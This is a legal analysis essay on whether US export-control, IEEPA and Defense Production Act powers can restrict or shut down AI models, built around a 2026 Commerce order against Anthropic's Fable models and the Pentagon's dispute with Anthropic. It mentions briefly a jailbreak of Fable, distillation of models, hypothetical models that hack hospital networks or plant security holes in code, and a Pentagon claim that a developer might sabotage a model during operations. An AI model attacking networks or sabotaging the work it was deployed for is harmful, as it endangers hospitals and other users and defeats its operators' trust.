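Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating access as an export is a considerable stretch, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department's export bureau explained that a release has to reveal something about the technology, so briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and potential access to technology is not one either.

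The bureau had also answered a very similar question about cloud computing. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown's lawyers wrote about the order at the end of June. Advisory opinions don't bind the government forever, but a court would probably want to know why the bureau had abandoned a settled reading in a private letter to one company.

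The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. The rule on deemed exports covers source code but not object code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code. Someone with a copy of a program's object code has much more to work with than someone who can only send questions to a model, so it would be odd if only the model's user had received a controlled release.

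The Remote Access Security Act is a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Its supporters mainly had in mind Chinese companies renting time on advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee. Nearly two weeks after the Anthropic order of June 12, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill and describing remote access as a loophole in the law. If that description was right, Commerce did not have the power it used in the order.

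This last argument is weaker than it looks, though. Courts are wary of using a later bill to interpret an earlier statute, because the members who voted in 2026 are not the Congress that passed the statute in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists. The vote is useful evidence of how people in Washington understood the law before June, but it does not prove they were right.

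### The government's best replies

Commerce could argue that repeated use of a model eventually gives away the model. In distillation, somebody sends a trained model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another one. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities this way. The Harvard essay answers with the comparison to object code, where the law ignores the possibility of laborious copying. I think the government's argument is stronger than this comparison suggests, because distillation is a known practice.

 

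Even so, distillation takes an enormous number of queries. Concern about it could justify limits on bulk use or on particular customers much more easily than a ban on a Canadian developer asking for help with a few lines of code.

A different reply would treat the model's answers, rather than the model itself, as the controlled technology. The Act defines technology to include information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's output could meet that definition if it helped someone build or operate a controlled hacking tool. This avoids the release problem, because the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick required a licence for the two models by name, and he did not identify any dangerous category of answers or any controlled item that they would help to make. To defend a total ban this way, the government would have to show that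 Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which brings the argument back to the disputed jailbreak.

The wording of the statute also gives Commerce some room to read "export" broadly. Congress wrote that the term *includes* certain things, so it may cover others as well. Congress also told the president to control Americans' activities relating to foreign military intelligence services, whether or not they export anything. If Anthropic were knowingly serving a Chinese military-intelligence unit, that provision might well let the government stop it, even though the model never left the server. The provision would support an order covering that customer and others like it, but not one covering all foreigners.

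Another possible defense for Anthropic is that the export rules exempt software a company has already distributed widely. The Harvard essay calls this defense plausible, but Anthropic can't easily argue both that its customers never received the model and that it had published the model to them. The essay also treats the Berman Amendment, the exception for informational materials in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as a limit that export controls lack, but section 4813(b) of the 2018 Act carries it over.

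The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's own foreign employees, at least those who could handle the weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls, and giving a foreign engineer access to them looks like an ordinary deemed export. But the company may have needed some of these employees to repair the flaw. For the millions of ordinary users, the case against the order seems clearly stronger than the case for it, though a judge inclined to defer to the executive on national security could have upheld it.

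### Why *Legion LegalTech v. United States* produced no ruling

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to block only the users the order covered. Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

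A week later, the order was no longer in force. Legion dropped the suit once access had returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the court never decided what counts as a release. Legion could perhaps have continued, because a defendant can't normally end a case just by stopping the disputed conduct if it remains free to start again, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option. But a small company whose tools were working again had little reason to pay for further litigation.

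Anthropic would have been the more natural plaintiff, since the order was addressed to it. It was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate blacklisting, but this time it chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer's lawyers think other companies may also get faster and better results by negotiating than by suing. They are probably right. But if the company under an order always negotiates, and the order ends before a customer's case gets far, Commerce can keep using a doubtful power without a court deciding whether it has that power.

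### What the order could not have reached

The Act's definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens, permanent residents, certain refugees and companies incorporated in the United States. A lawful order under the Act could therefore leave a model running for most people in the country. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can check those details when another letter arrives, it may be able to cut off only foreign persons.

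Export controls are poorly suited to dangers that come from inside the country. They would not stop an American criminal from using a model to attack hospitals, or require a developer to shut down a system that was misbehaving on the developer's own servers. The June order restricted who could receive the models but did not forbid Anthropic to run them. The Remote Access Security Act would not change this, because it also concerns access by foreigners.

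Export controls are also limited once a model's weights are public. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9, the published-software exemption would have been a serious obstacle to any order three days later, and an order would not have removed the copies already made. Congress recognized a version of this problem in the Act, declaring that controls imposed by one country are generally less effective on items widely available from foreign sources. Kimi K2.7 stayed online throughout the 18 days that Fable was off, and in Anthropic's tests it could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do.

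## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act: foreign threats, apps and software

Export controls cover technology that leaves the country, so they are little use against a Chinese chatbot that Americans open in a browser. The government would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) instead, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in both directions after declaring an emergency. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which IEEPA was the only or main legal basis for 65 of 71 national emergencies.

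Officials could probably use IEEPA to shut a Chinese AI service out of the American market if they chose their reasons carefully. The law is weaker against an American company, and it hardly applies to a model that only Americans use.

### What the president must show

The president can use IEEPA only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He has to declare a national emergency about that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. The dealings he restricts must also involve property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has some interest.

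If he meets those conditions, the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* allows him to investigate, regulate, prevent or prohibit almost any use, transfer, import or export of the property. Under the statute, he can also "nullify" or "void" an existing deal, or "direct and compel" people to act. His restrictions bind anyone subject to American jurisdiction, so he can make an American cloud company drop a foreign customer.

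Some of the smaller provisions would matter in an AI emergency. Since 2001 the president has been able to block dealings in property during an investigation, so he need not wait until officials know exactly what a model did. He can demand records under oath, possibly including a hosting company's logs. Companies are not liable for obeying an order in good faith, so a cloud provider could cut off a customer without worrying about a breach-of-contract claim. The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately afterwards, but he does not need its approval.

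### What Congress put out of reach

IEEPA has four exceptions. The president may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly":

- personal communications that involve no transfer of anything of value
- donations such as food, clothing and medicine that people send to relieve suffering, unless he makes certain findings
- imports or exports of information or informational materials
- transactions that ordinarily go with travel

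The Berman Amendment, the exception for informational materials, causes the most trouble for orders against software. Congress added it in 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books from countries under embargo and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for Cuban material. In 1994 Congress widened it to cover information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's non-exhaustive list of examples includes posters, phonograph records, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. According to the conference report on the 1994 change, no embargo should restrict information that the First Amendment protects.

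Congress wrote the exception without chatbots or apps with a hundred million users in mind. Judges first had to decide how it applied to an app of that size in 2020.

### The attempt to ban TikTok and WeChat

In May 2019 Donald Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The order banned transactions in technology from suppliers owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, if the commerce secretary found that the transactions posed an undue risk of sabotage or an unacceptable risk to national security. It did not name any country or company.

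On August 6, 2020, Trump used that emergency to issue orders against two Chinese apps. TikTok, the video app, had more than 100 million American users. WeChat, which combines messaging, social media and payments, had about 19 million regular U.S. users. Trump justified both orders by saying that the Chinese Communist Party might obtain Americans' data and might use the apps for censorship and disinformation. He gave the Commerce Department 45 days to decide which transactions to ban.

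Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross published his lists on September 18, targeting the companies that kept the apps running. App stores would have to stop offering or updating TikTok on September 27, and hosting companies and internet carriers would have to drop it on November 12. WeChat would lose all of this support on September 20. Users could still legally open either app, but it would eventually stop working. Commerce could use the same method against a foreign chatbot whose developer ignored the department, as long as the service depended on American app stores or servers.

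Neither ban took effect. WeChat's users won first, on September 19, the day before the ban on the app was due to start. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the ban raised serious questions under the First Amendment and suspended it nationwide. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental-health charity whose clients were mostly elderly or spoke little English, and WeChat was the only online tool many of them could use. Beeler accepted that China posed a significant threat in general, but she called the specific evidence about WeChat "modest" and said the government had narrower options, such as keeping the app off official devices. She was not persuaded by the plaintiffs' IEEPA claim, but they had argued only that the ban affected personal communications and had not relied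 on the Berman Amendment.

TikTok's owner did rely on it. On September 27, a few hours before the app-store ban was due to begin, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington suspended that part of the order, finding that it probably violated IEEPA (*TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, D.D.C. 2020). Three people who made their living from TikTok videos had also sued in Philadelphia. The judge there refused them emergency relief on September 26, but on October 30 she blocked the whole list (*Marland v. Trump*, E.D. Pa. 2020). Nichols did the same in a second opinion on December 7, because the government had appealed and the Philadelphia injunction might not last (*TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, D.D.C. 2020).

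Nichols also found that Ross had probably acted arbitrarily. Trump had separately ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business, and Ross's staff had written that a complete sale would remove the risk. Yet Ross had set the ban to begin on November 12 whether or not ByteDance sold. A company can bring this kind of claim against an agency acting under IEEPA, but not against the president, because the Administrative Procedure Act covers only agencies. Congress has largely ruled out such claims for export controls.

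The appeals never produced a ruling on the merits. Joe Biden revoked both orders in June 2021 through the White House's *Protecting Americans' Sensitive Data From Foreign Adversaries* (2021). In 2024 the government tried again to force a sale, this time through a statute that Congress passed for that purpose.

### Purpose or effect

The two courts that ruled for TikTok disagreed about what it means to regulate information "indirectly", and an AI company's case could depend on which of them was right.

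Nichols looked at the government's purpose. In his view, the Berman Amendment does not stop officials from controlling something they are allowed to control, even if doing so incidentally burdens information. For example, the government might be able to shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs with its newspapers, but it could not do so to stop Russian propaganda, even indirectly by forbidding banks and ink suppliers to deal with the paper. Ross failed this test because his department's stated aims were to stop propaganda from coming in and data from going out, and it had defined the data as "text, images, video, and audio", which covers nearly everything on TikTok.

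The Pennsylvania court judged Ross's order by its effect, regardless of his motives. Before 1988 the government had often defended sanctions by calling their effect on information incidental, and in the court's view Congress added the word "indirectly" to end that defense. The order would stop 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with the rest of the world, so the court considered it an indirect restriction on information.

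An order against an AI model could pass one test and fail the other. Suppose Commerce banned a foreign chatbot because criminals were using it to hack hospitals. Nichols would probably have let the order stand, at least under IEEPA, because its purpose has nothing to do with ideas or propaganda. The Pennsylvania court would have asked how many people lost a source of information. Nichols's reading fits the word "regulate" better, since regulating usually means aiming at something. But it also makes the exception depend on how carefully officials write the record, and it is hard to believe that Congress wanted that. Higher courts have not settled the question for apps.

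### Kaspersky, and how to withdraw installed software

Commerce was more successful at restricting software that does not carry other people's speech. Its supply-chain rules, based on Executive Order 13873, allow it to review technology from a foreign adversary's companies and prohibit types of transactions it finds too risky. In June 2024, it used these rules to impose a full ban for the first time, against Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company.

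The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), announced on June 20, covered Kaspersky's cybersecurity and antivirus software, including copies built into other companies' products. According to Holland & Knight (2024), Kaspersky could make no new agreements with Americans from July 20. From September 29 it could no longer send updates to software already in use, or run the Kaspersky Security Network, its online service, in the United States. The bureau also put three Kaspersky companies, two Russian and one British, on a trade blacklist.

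Crosby (2024), in *BIS's OICTS issues first Final Determination prohibiting Russian Kaspersky software*, explained that people who kept using Kaspersky's antivirus program would face no penalty but would stop getting the signature updates it needed to recognize new viruses. Commerce did not order anyone to delete the program. Antivirus software quickly becomes outdated without updates, so Commerce could leave customers to replace it on their own and give them three months to do it.

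That method would work even faster on a hosted AI model. Against an open-weight model, a ban on updates would merely stop Americans from getting the next version. To reach the copies they already had, the president would have to forbid Americans to use them. The verbs in the statute include power over "use", but the copies would have to remain property in which a foreigner has an interest. (A Chinese developer that keeps the copyright arguably has one.)

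The Kaspersky ban also gives the government an encouraging precedent for writing a narrow ban. Commerce exempted Kaspersky's threat-intelligence and training services and purely informational or educational consulting, according to Fenwick's *BIS Prohibits Transactions with Kaspersky Lab in Its First Final ICTS Determination* (2024). These exemptions look like an effort to avoid conflict with the Berman Amendment. A regulator could try the same with AI, for instance by banning a foreign coding agent that has access to company networks but not the same developer's published research. The precedent is much less encouraging about speed, because the bureau seems to have opened the case in 2021, three years before the ban, judging by the case number, ICTS-2021-002.

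### What *Learning Resources* took away

In February 2025 Trump began using IEEPA to impose tariffs, which no president had done since Congress passed the act in 1977. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them.

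The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine and found no clear authorization for tariffs. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. Because only three justices relied on the doctrine, that part of Roberts's opinion does not bind lower courts.

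The decision leaves intact the president's powers to block, nullify and prohibit, which are the ones that matter for switching off an AI system. The Court used these powers to explain why tariffs did not belong among them. It observed that presidents use them when "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and that none of them raises money. The government had argued that the power to ban an import includes the lesser power to tax it, but the Court answered that taxing is a different kind of power. So a president can still forbid Americans to deal with a foreign AI company, but letting the company back in for a fee would be legally risky.

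The ruling still gives challengers some new arguments. The government had asked the Court to apply the major questions doctrine more leniently because IEEPA is an emergency law about foreign affairs. Roberts refused, writing that "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine". Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) predicts that litigants will also use his opinion against sanctions and trade controls, especially where a president finds a new power in an old statute. That description would fit an order to withdraw an American AI model much better than a ban on a Russian or Chinese product, because presidents have always used IEEPA to keep out foreign property.

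A challenger would also have to wait. The lower courts that ruled against the tariffs paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled. By then the government had collected an estimated $170 billion.

### Are a model's answers informational materials?

The argument for protecting a chatbot's answers is that they are usually text, and sometimes pictures or video, and Congress protected information in any format. Congress also told the courts that its list of protected materials was not complete. In the TikTok case, the government did not dispute that the videos qualified. The president could not keep out a foreign company's pamphlet explaining tax law, and it would be strange if he could block the same explanation because a model had written it. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June 2026 order, argued that both the model and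 its outputs were informational materials, and the Harvard Law Review essay on that order calls the argument at least arguable.

The government's best response relies on the Treasury's sanctions rules for Iran, which do not protect material that is "not fully created and in existence" when the parties make their deal. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania accepted this limit. It distinguished mass-produced material, which the president can't restrict, from work made to order for a particular buyer, which he can. A chatbot's answer closely fits the second category, because it does not exist until a customer asks for it and the model writes it for that customer.

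That argument has two weaknesses. Nichols rejected the Treasury's rule as too sweeping, so the rule may not help the government in Washington, where companies often sue. The Pennsylvania court, which had to follow *Amirnazmi*, thought the appeals judges had cared mainly about the "robust exchange" of information. Blocking one custom job for one Iranian buyer hardly affects that exchange, but cutting off a service with tens of millions of users might, even if each answer is tailored to one user.

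The content of a model's answer could matter too. Working code that breaks into a hospital's network can be used as well as read, so a judge could treat it more like a tool than a publication. But an order against the whole model would also stop it from providing recipes and homework help.

Published weights meet the test for mass-produced material much better than a model's answers do, because they are a finished file, identical for everyone who downloads it. The statute even lists CD-ROMs. The difficulty is that people cannot read weights. In discussing the First Amendment, Bullock and his co-authors suggest that the case for restricting weights may be stronger than for other software because weights only tell a computer what to do. They also find it unclear whether IEEPA's exceptions cover sending weights abroad.

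The exception for personal communications probably matters less. It was written with letters and telephone calls in mind, and a chatbot is not obviously a person. Nichols held that the value TikTok gained from carrying its users' messages did not count as a transfer of value, because TikTok was not a party to them. That reasoning may not protect a chatbot, because the company behind it is a party to the conversation and paying subscribers give it money.

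### A hosted Chinese model

The easiest case for the government would be a popular model that a Chinese company runs on its own servers and Americans use through an app. The service belongs to a foreign company, and a threat from it would have a foreign source. The president would not need to declare a new emergency, provided he had kept renewing the one from 2019. Bullock and his co-authors think IEEPA could also support a milder measure, such as requiring foreign companies to follow safety rules before they sell subscriptions in the United States.

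The company and its users would cite the TikTok rulings and argue that a ban would stop the model from bringing information into the country. Officials would repeat Ross's mistake if they complained about Communist Party propaganda in the model's answers. Complaining that Americans' prompts were going to China could be a less obvious form of the same mistake, because prompts are text and the government lost with a very similar argument about TikTok's data.

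An order would be easier to defend in court if it rested on something the model does, such as evidence that it plants security holes in the code it writes or that its agents attack the networks they connect to. Such an order would resemble the Kaspersky ban and should survive Nichols's test. Users could still raise the First Amendment, but Beeler gave great weight to the lack of any substitute for WeChat, and most people who lose one chatbot can switch to another. Officials would also have to consider obvious alternatives, such as letting an American company host the model if the Chinese company had published the weights. That would deal with spying but not with security holes.

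On balance, the government should win this case if it has real evidence of sabotage or hacking, but it could easily lose if it mainly objects to the content of the model's output.

### An American model with foreign users

Using IEEPA would have avoided the problem Commerce had in June 2026 of treating remote use as an export. The act requires only that a foreigner have an interest in the property being regulated, and a foreign customer arguably has one in a paid subscription. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Bullock and his co-authors suggest that the president could require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad.

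The president would need a suitable emergency. The one declared in 2019 concerns foreign technology coming into the country, and according to the Harvard essay, it is a poor fit for an order that keeps an American product from leaving. A better candidate is the emergency Barack Obama declared in April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. Biden relied on it in 2023 when he told Commerce to make American cloud companies check the identities of their foreign customers, and the plan drew much less opposition than his other orders to AI developers.

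But the threat has to come from abroad. That is easy to show when Chinese or Russian intelligence is using a model, and much harder when a Canadian lawyer is using it to draft documents. Adversaries might get access through friendly countries, but a flaw in an American company's safeguards is a domestic problem until a foreigner exploits it, and a judge might ask for evidence that one had.

The Berman Amendment applies to exports as well as imports, but it does not protect the export of material that the government was already controlling under two sections of an older export law. For one of those sections, the exception covers only controls against terrorism and weapons proliferation. Congress repealed both sections in 2018. The government would argue that Congress never meant to protect dangerous technology, and a challenger would answer that an exception tied to a repealed law cannot support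 an order.

IEEPA is therefore a reasonable basis for cutting off particular foreign customers or a whole hostile country. It is not clearly better than export controls for an order against every foreigner, and it would give a company more ways to challenge the order. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. The president can act without one, as Trump did when his WeChat order dispensed with prior notice, but he would have to sign an order himself.

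### An American model used only at home

IEEPA looks like the wrong law for stopping a model that begins doing serious damage if the model belongs to an American company, runs in an American data center and has only American customers. Nothing about the threat is foreign, and neither the model nor its customers seem to involve foreign property.

A lawyer could still try to argue that the act covers a big AI company's model, because it applies to property in which a foreigner has "any interest", and these companies have foreign investors, suppliers and staff. A foreign government might also have stolen access to the model, or hackers abroad might be steering it. If hackers were steering it, the president could reasonably declare an emergency, freeze their accounts and forbid anyone to provide them with services.

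That would not let the president order a general shutdown. If a small foreign shareholding were enough, he could use IEEPA to close almost any large American company, so all three groups on the Supreme Court would have reason to hesitate. Roberts and the two justices who joined him would want clear words from Congress. Kagan's group would read the phrase in its context, and Jackson, writing separately, described the law's purpose as controlling "foreign property transactions". Even the dissenters, who thought tariffs were an ordinary way to regulate imports, defended a power over foreign trade.

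The source of the threat is the harder obstacle. If the model is dangerous because its American developer trained it badly, the threat is domestic, even if the developer has foreign investors. To stop it, a president would need a law that covers domestic industry.

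## The Defense Production Act: power to compel work, not plainly to stop it

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct American industry. The president needs no foreign threat or declared emergency to use it, and it plainly covers an American company running a model in an American data center. But it mostly empowers the president to make companies produce, deliver or report things. An official who wanted a model switched off would have to argue that stopping work is one way of directing it. A wartime Supreme Court decision supports part of that argument, but it would probably not justify a complete and lasting shutdown.

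### What the president can demand

The Act's strongest powers are in Title I. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates two functions. A priority order moves the government to the front of a company's queue, so an agency would get the same AI model as every other customer, only sooner. Agencies routinely buy equipment, software and IT services this way. The president can also make a capable company accept a contract it doesn't want, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has rarely used it since.

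For most Title I orders, the president only has to decide that the order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Act defines national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so an order to stop a model attacking hospitals would probably qualify. The test is stricter if he wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

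Title VII lets officials demand reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas when necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. They must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure no other agency already has adequate data.

Willfully disobeying an order under either title can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, and the penalties are far lighter than those for breaking export controls. Executives would still worry about prison, and the government can ask a court to order compliance. The Act also protects companies from liability for contracts they break by obeying an order.

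### An emergency power that keeps expiring

Title I and the power to collect information expire unless Congress renews them. Congress let them lapse on September 30, 2025, and revived them that November until January 30, 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Congress later renewed them until September 30, 2026.

Congress has since extended the Act, but only from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and changed nothing else in it (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The extension was part of a stopgap spending law that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Donald Trump signed the law on September 2. In October, he used the Defense Production Act to boost oil production, according to Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026).

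Those votes don't suggest much opposition to the Act. But Congress has been renewing it inside spending bills, so a budget fight unrelated to AI could leave the president without it. Unless Congress renews it again, he will lose the power to issue new Title I orders after December 11.

### Why a production power fits a shutdown badly

The government could try to treat a shutdown as a service and order the developer to provide it, perhaps through a contract to withdraw and repair the model. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for a service it doesn't perform, unless the department directs otherwise. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military appeals court, thinks the statute doesn't clearly let the government compel a company to provide products it doesn't ordinarily supply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the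 Department of Homeland Security read the statute more broadly.

A demand for a repaired model would raise the same question. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than an existing one, although the Act defines services to include developing critical technology. He compares the problem with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, an effort that a magistrate judge in New York refused to support. The government would have a stronger case under the Act, because Congress wrote it to compel production, while the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders.

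The Act would be more useful for getting help with a shutdown carried out under another law, though that help would not itself make the developer stop. Officials could get priority access to a security firm's investigators or a cloud provider's engineers. They could also use Title VII to find out which data centers were running the model, if they could connect the inquiry to administering the Act.

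### Taking away the computers

The best argument for a DPA shutdown starts with the computers that run the model. Chips are materials and data centers are facilities, so the president can allocate both. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation directive can require a company to stop making something, forbid the use of selected facilities, or divert them to another purpose.

Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips from three cloud providers, and its model starts breaking into hospital networks. The homeland security secretary determines in writing that protecting the hospitals is a national defense program and needs computing power. The Commerce Department then directs the providers to take back the chips and reserve them for the response. The providers have little reason to refuse, since the Act shields them from the developer's claims for breach of contract. The model could be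 offline within hours without any action by the developer.

The Supreme Court accepted something similar in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), under a wartime statute with nearly the same allocation language. Officials had cut off a Washington fuel-oil dealer's supply for a year because it had ignored the rationing rules. The Court held that the power to allocate scarce oil included the power to withhold it from a dealer who distributed it badly.

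The Defense Production Act can be used to restrict companies as well as to make them do more. In April 2020, during the pandemic, FEMA used its allocation power under the Act to bar companies from exporting certain masks, respirators and gloves without its approval, so that supplies would stay in the country.

FEMA, however, wanted the masks it allocated. If the hospitals' defenders need 5,000 chips, taking the other 45,000 would only keep the model off, and the developer could argue that the allocation was a pretext. The Court in *Steuart* warned that it would view the case differently if officials had cut off the dealer for reasons unrelated to distributing oil. Using chips to attack hospitals is misuse, but it isn't quite the same as wasting a scarce supply.

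The government could leave the chips with the developer on condition that it didn't run the dangerous model, which would avoid having to find a use for every chip. The statute lets the president allocate "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. This is probably the government's best version of the argument, but it also comes closest to an outright product ban, and Congress could have written a power to ban products if it had wanted one.

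The Commerce Department's rules are another obstacle. Officials can use allocation only for shortages that priority orders can't solve without serious disruption, must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and can't make one company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. The department could change its rules, but doing so during a crisis would take time and make the order look improvised.

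The developer might also restart the model on other machines, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. To prevent that, officials would have to direct every cloud provider in the country, which might require them to make the stricter finding about the civilian market. Those orders still wouldn't reach copies abroad.

Rozenshtein thinks courts would be less willing to accept a DPA order the further it moves from priority access to an existing product, partly because of the major questions doctrine. The government has a better answer to that doctrine here than it had in the tariff case, because Congress clearly authorized presidents to direct the economy under this Act. A judge might let officials take computers for a few days if they really needed them, but an order meant to keep a model offline indefinitely would be much harder to defend.

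### Biden's reporting order

Joe Biden was the first president to apply the Act to AI developers in general. Section 4.2 of his October 2023 executive order used Title VII to make companies report on their most powerful models. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to describe their training plans, explain how they protected the model weights, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model behave dangerously. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too.

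Republicans called this overreach. The legal objection was that Congress let presidents gather information to manage defense production, while Biden wanted to supervise a privately funded commercial technology. His defenders could reply that the government can't plan for national defense without knowing what the industry can build, and that the statute gives the president wide discretion over what to ask.

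No court decided who was right. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

Rozenshtein thinks Biden's use of the DPA would make it harder for a company to argue that the act doesn't reach AI at all. But it is weak support for a shutdown, because Biden only asked companies for information, and a president's untested use of one title cannot establish what another allows.

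### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Thirteen months after Trump rescinded the order, his administration threatened Anthropic with the Act's much stronger Title I powers. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, explained in a long series of emails that Claude was not reliable enough for such work, and he offered to help the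 Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. He said he might instead use the DPA to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

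The legal question under the DPA was whether Claude without those terms would be the same product. The Pentagon could argue that it wanted only a different contract, since the model's weights and abilities would not change. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of its service and that it sold nobody an unrestricted version. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the Act's application to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the government had a slightly stronger case because the allocation power is broad.

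Hegseth didn't test it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal designation followed on March 3. It relied on two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which let the government exclude suppliers that endanger its information systems. A four-page memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations. Yet on the morning of March 4, its author emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

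Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. This undermined the sabotage theory. It also matters for any future shutdown order, because telling Anthropic to switch off Claude would not have stopped the copies on military systems. The designation could remove Claude from those systems but did not apply to the version the public was using.

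### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress sends challenges under section 4713 directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California granted the company a preliminary injunction. On April 8, the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war, but they agreed to hear the case quickly.

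In her final decision on August 27, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, had denied the company a proper chance to respond, and had violated section 3252. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was relying mainly on a lack of trust. Lin also reasoned that Hegseth's DPA threat undercut his case, because a company that officials thought essential to national security was unlikely to be a saboteur. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had violated the separation of powers.

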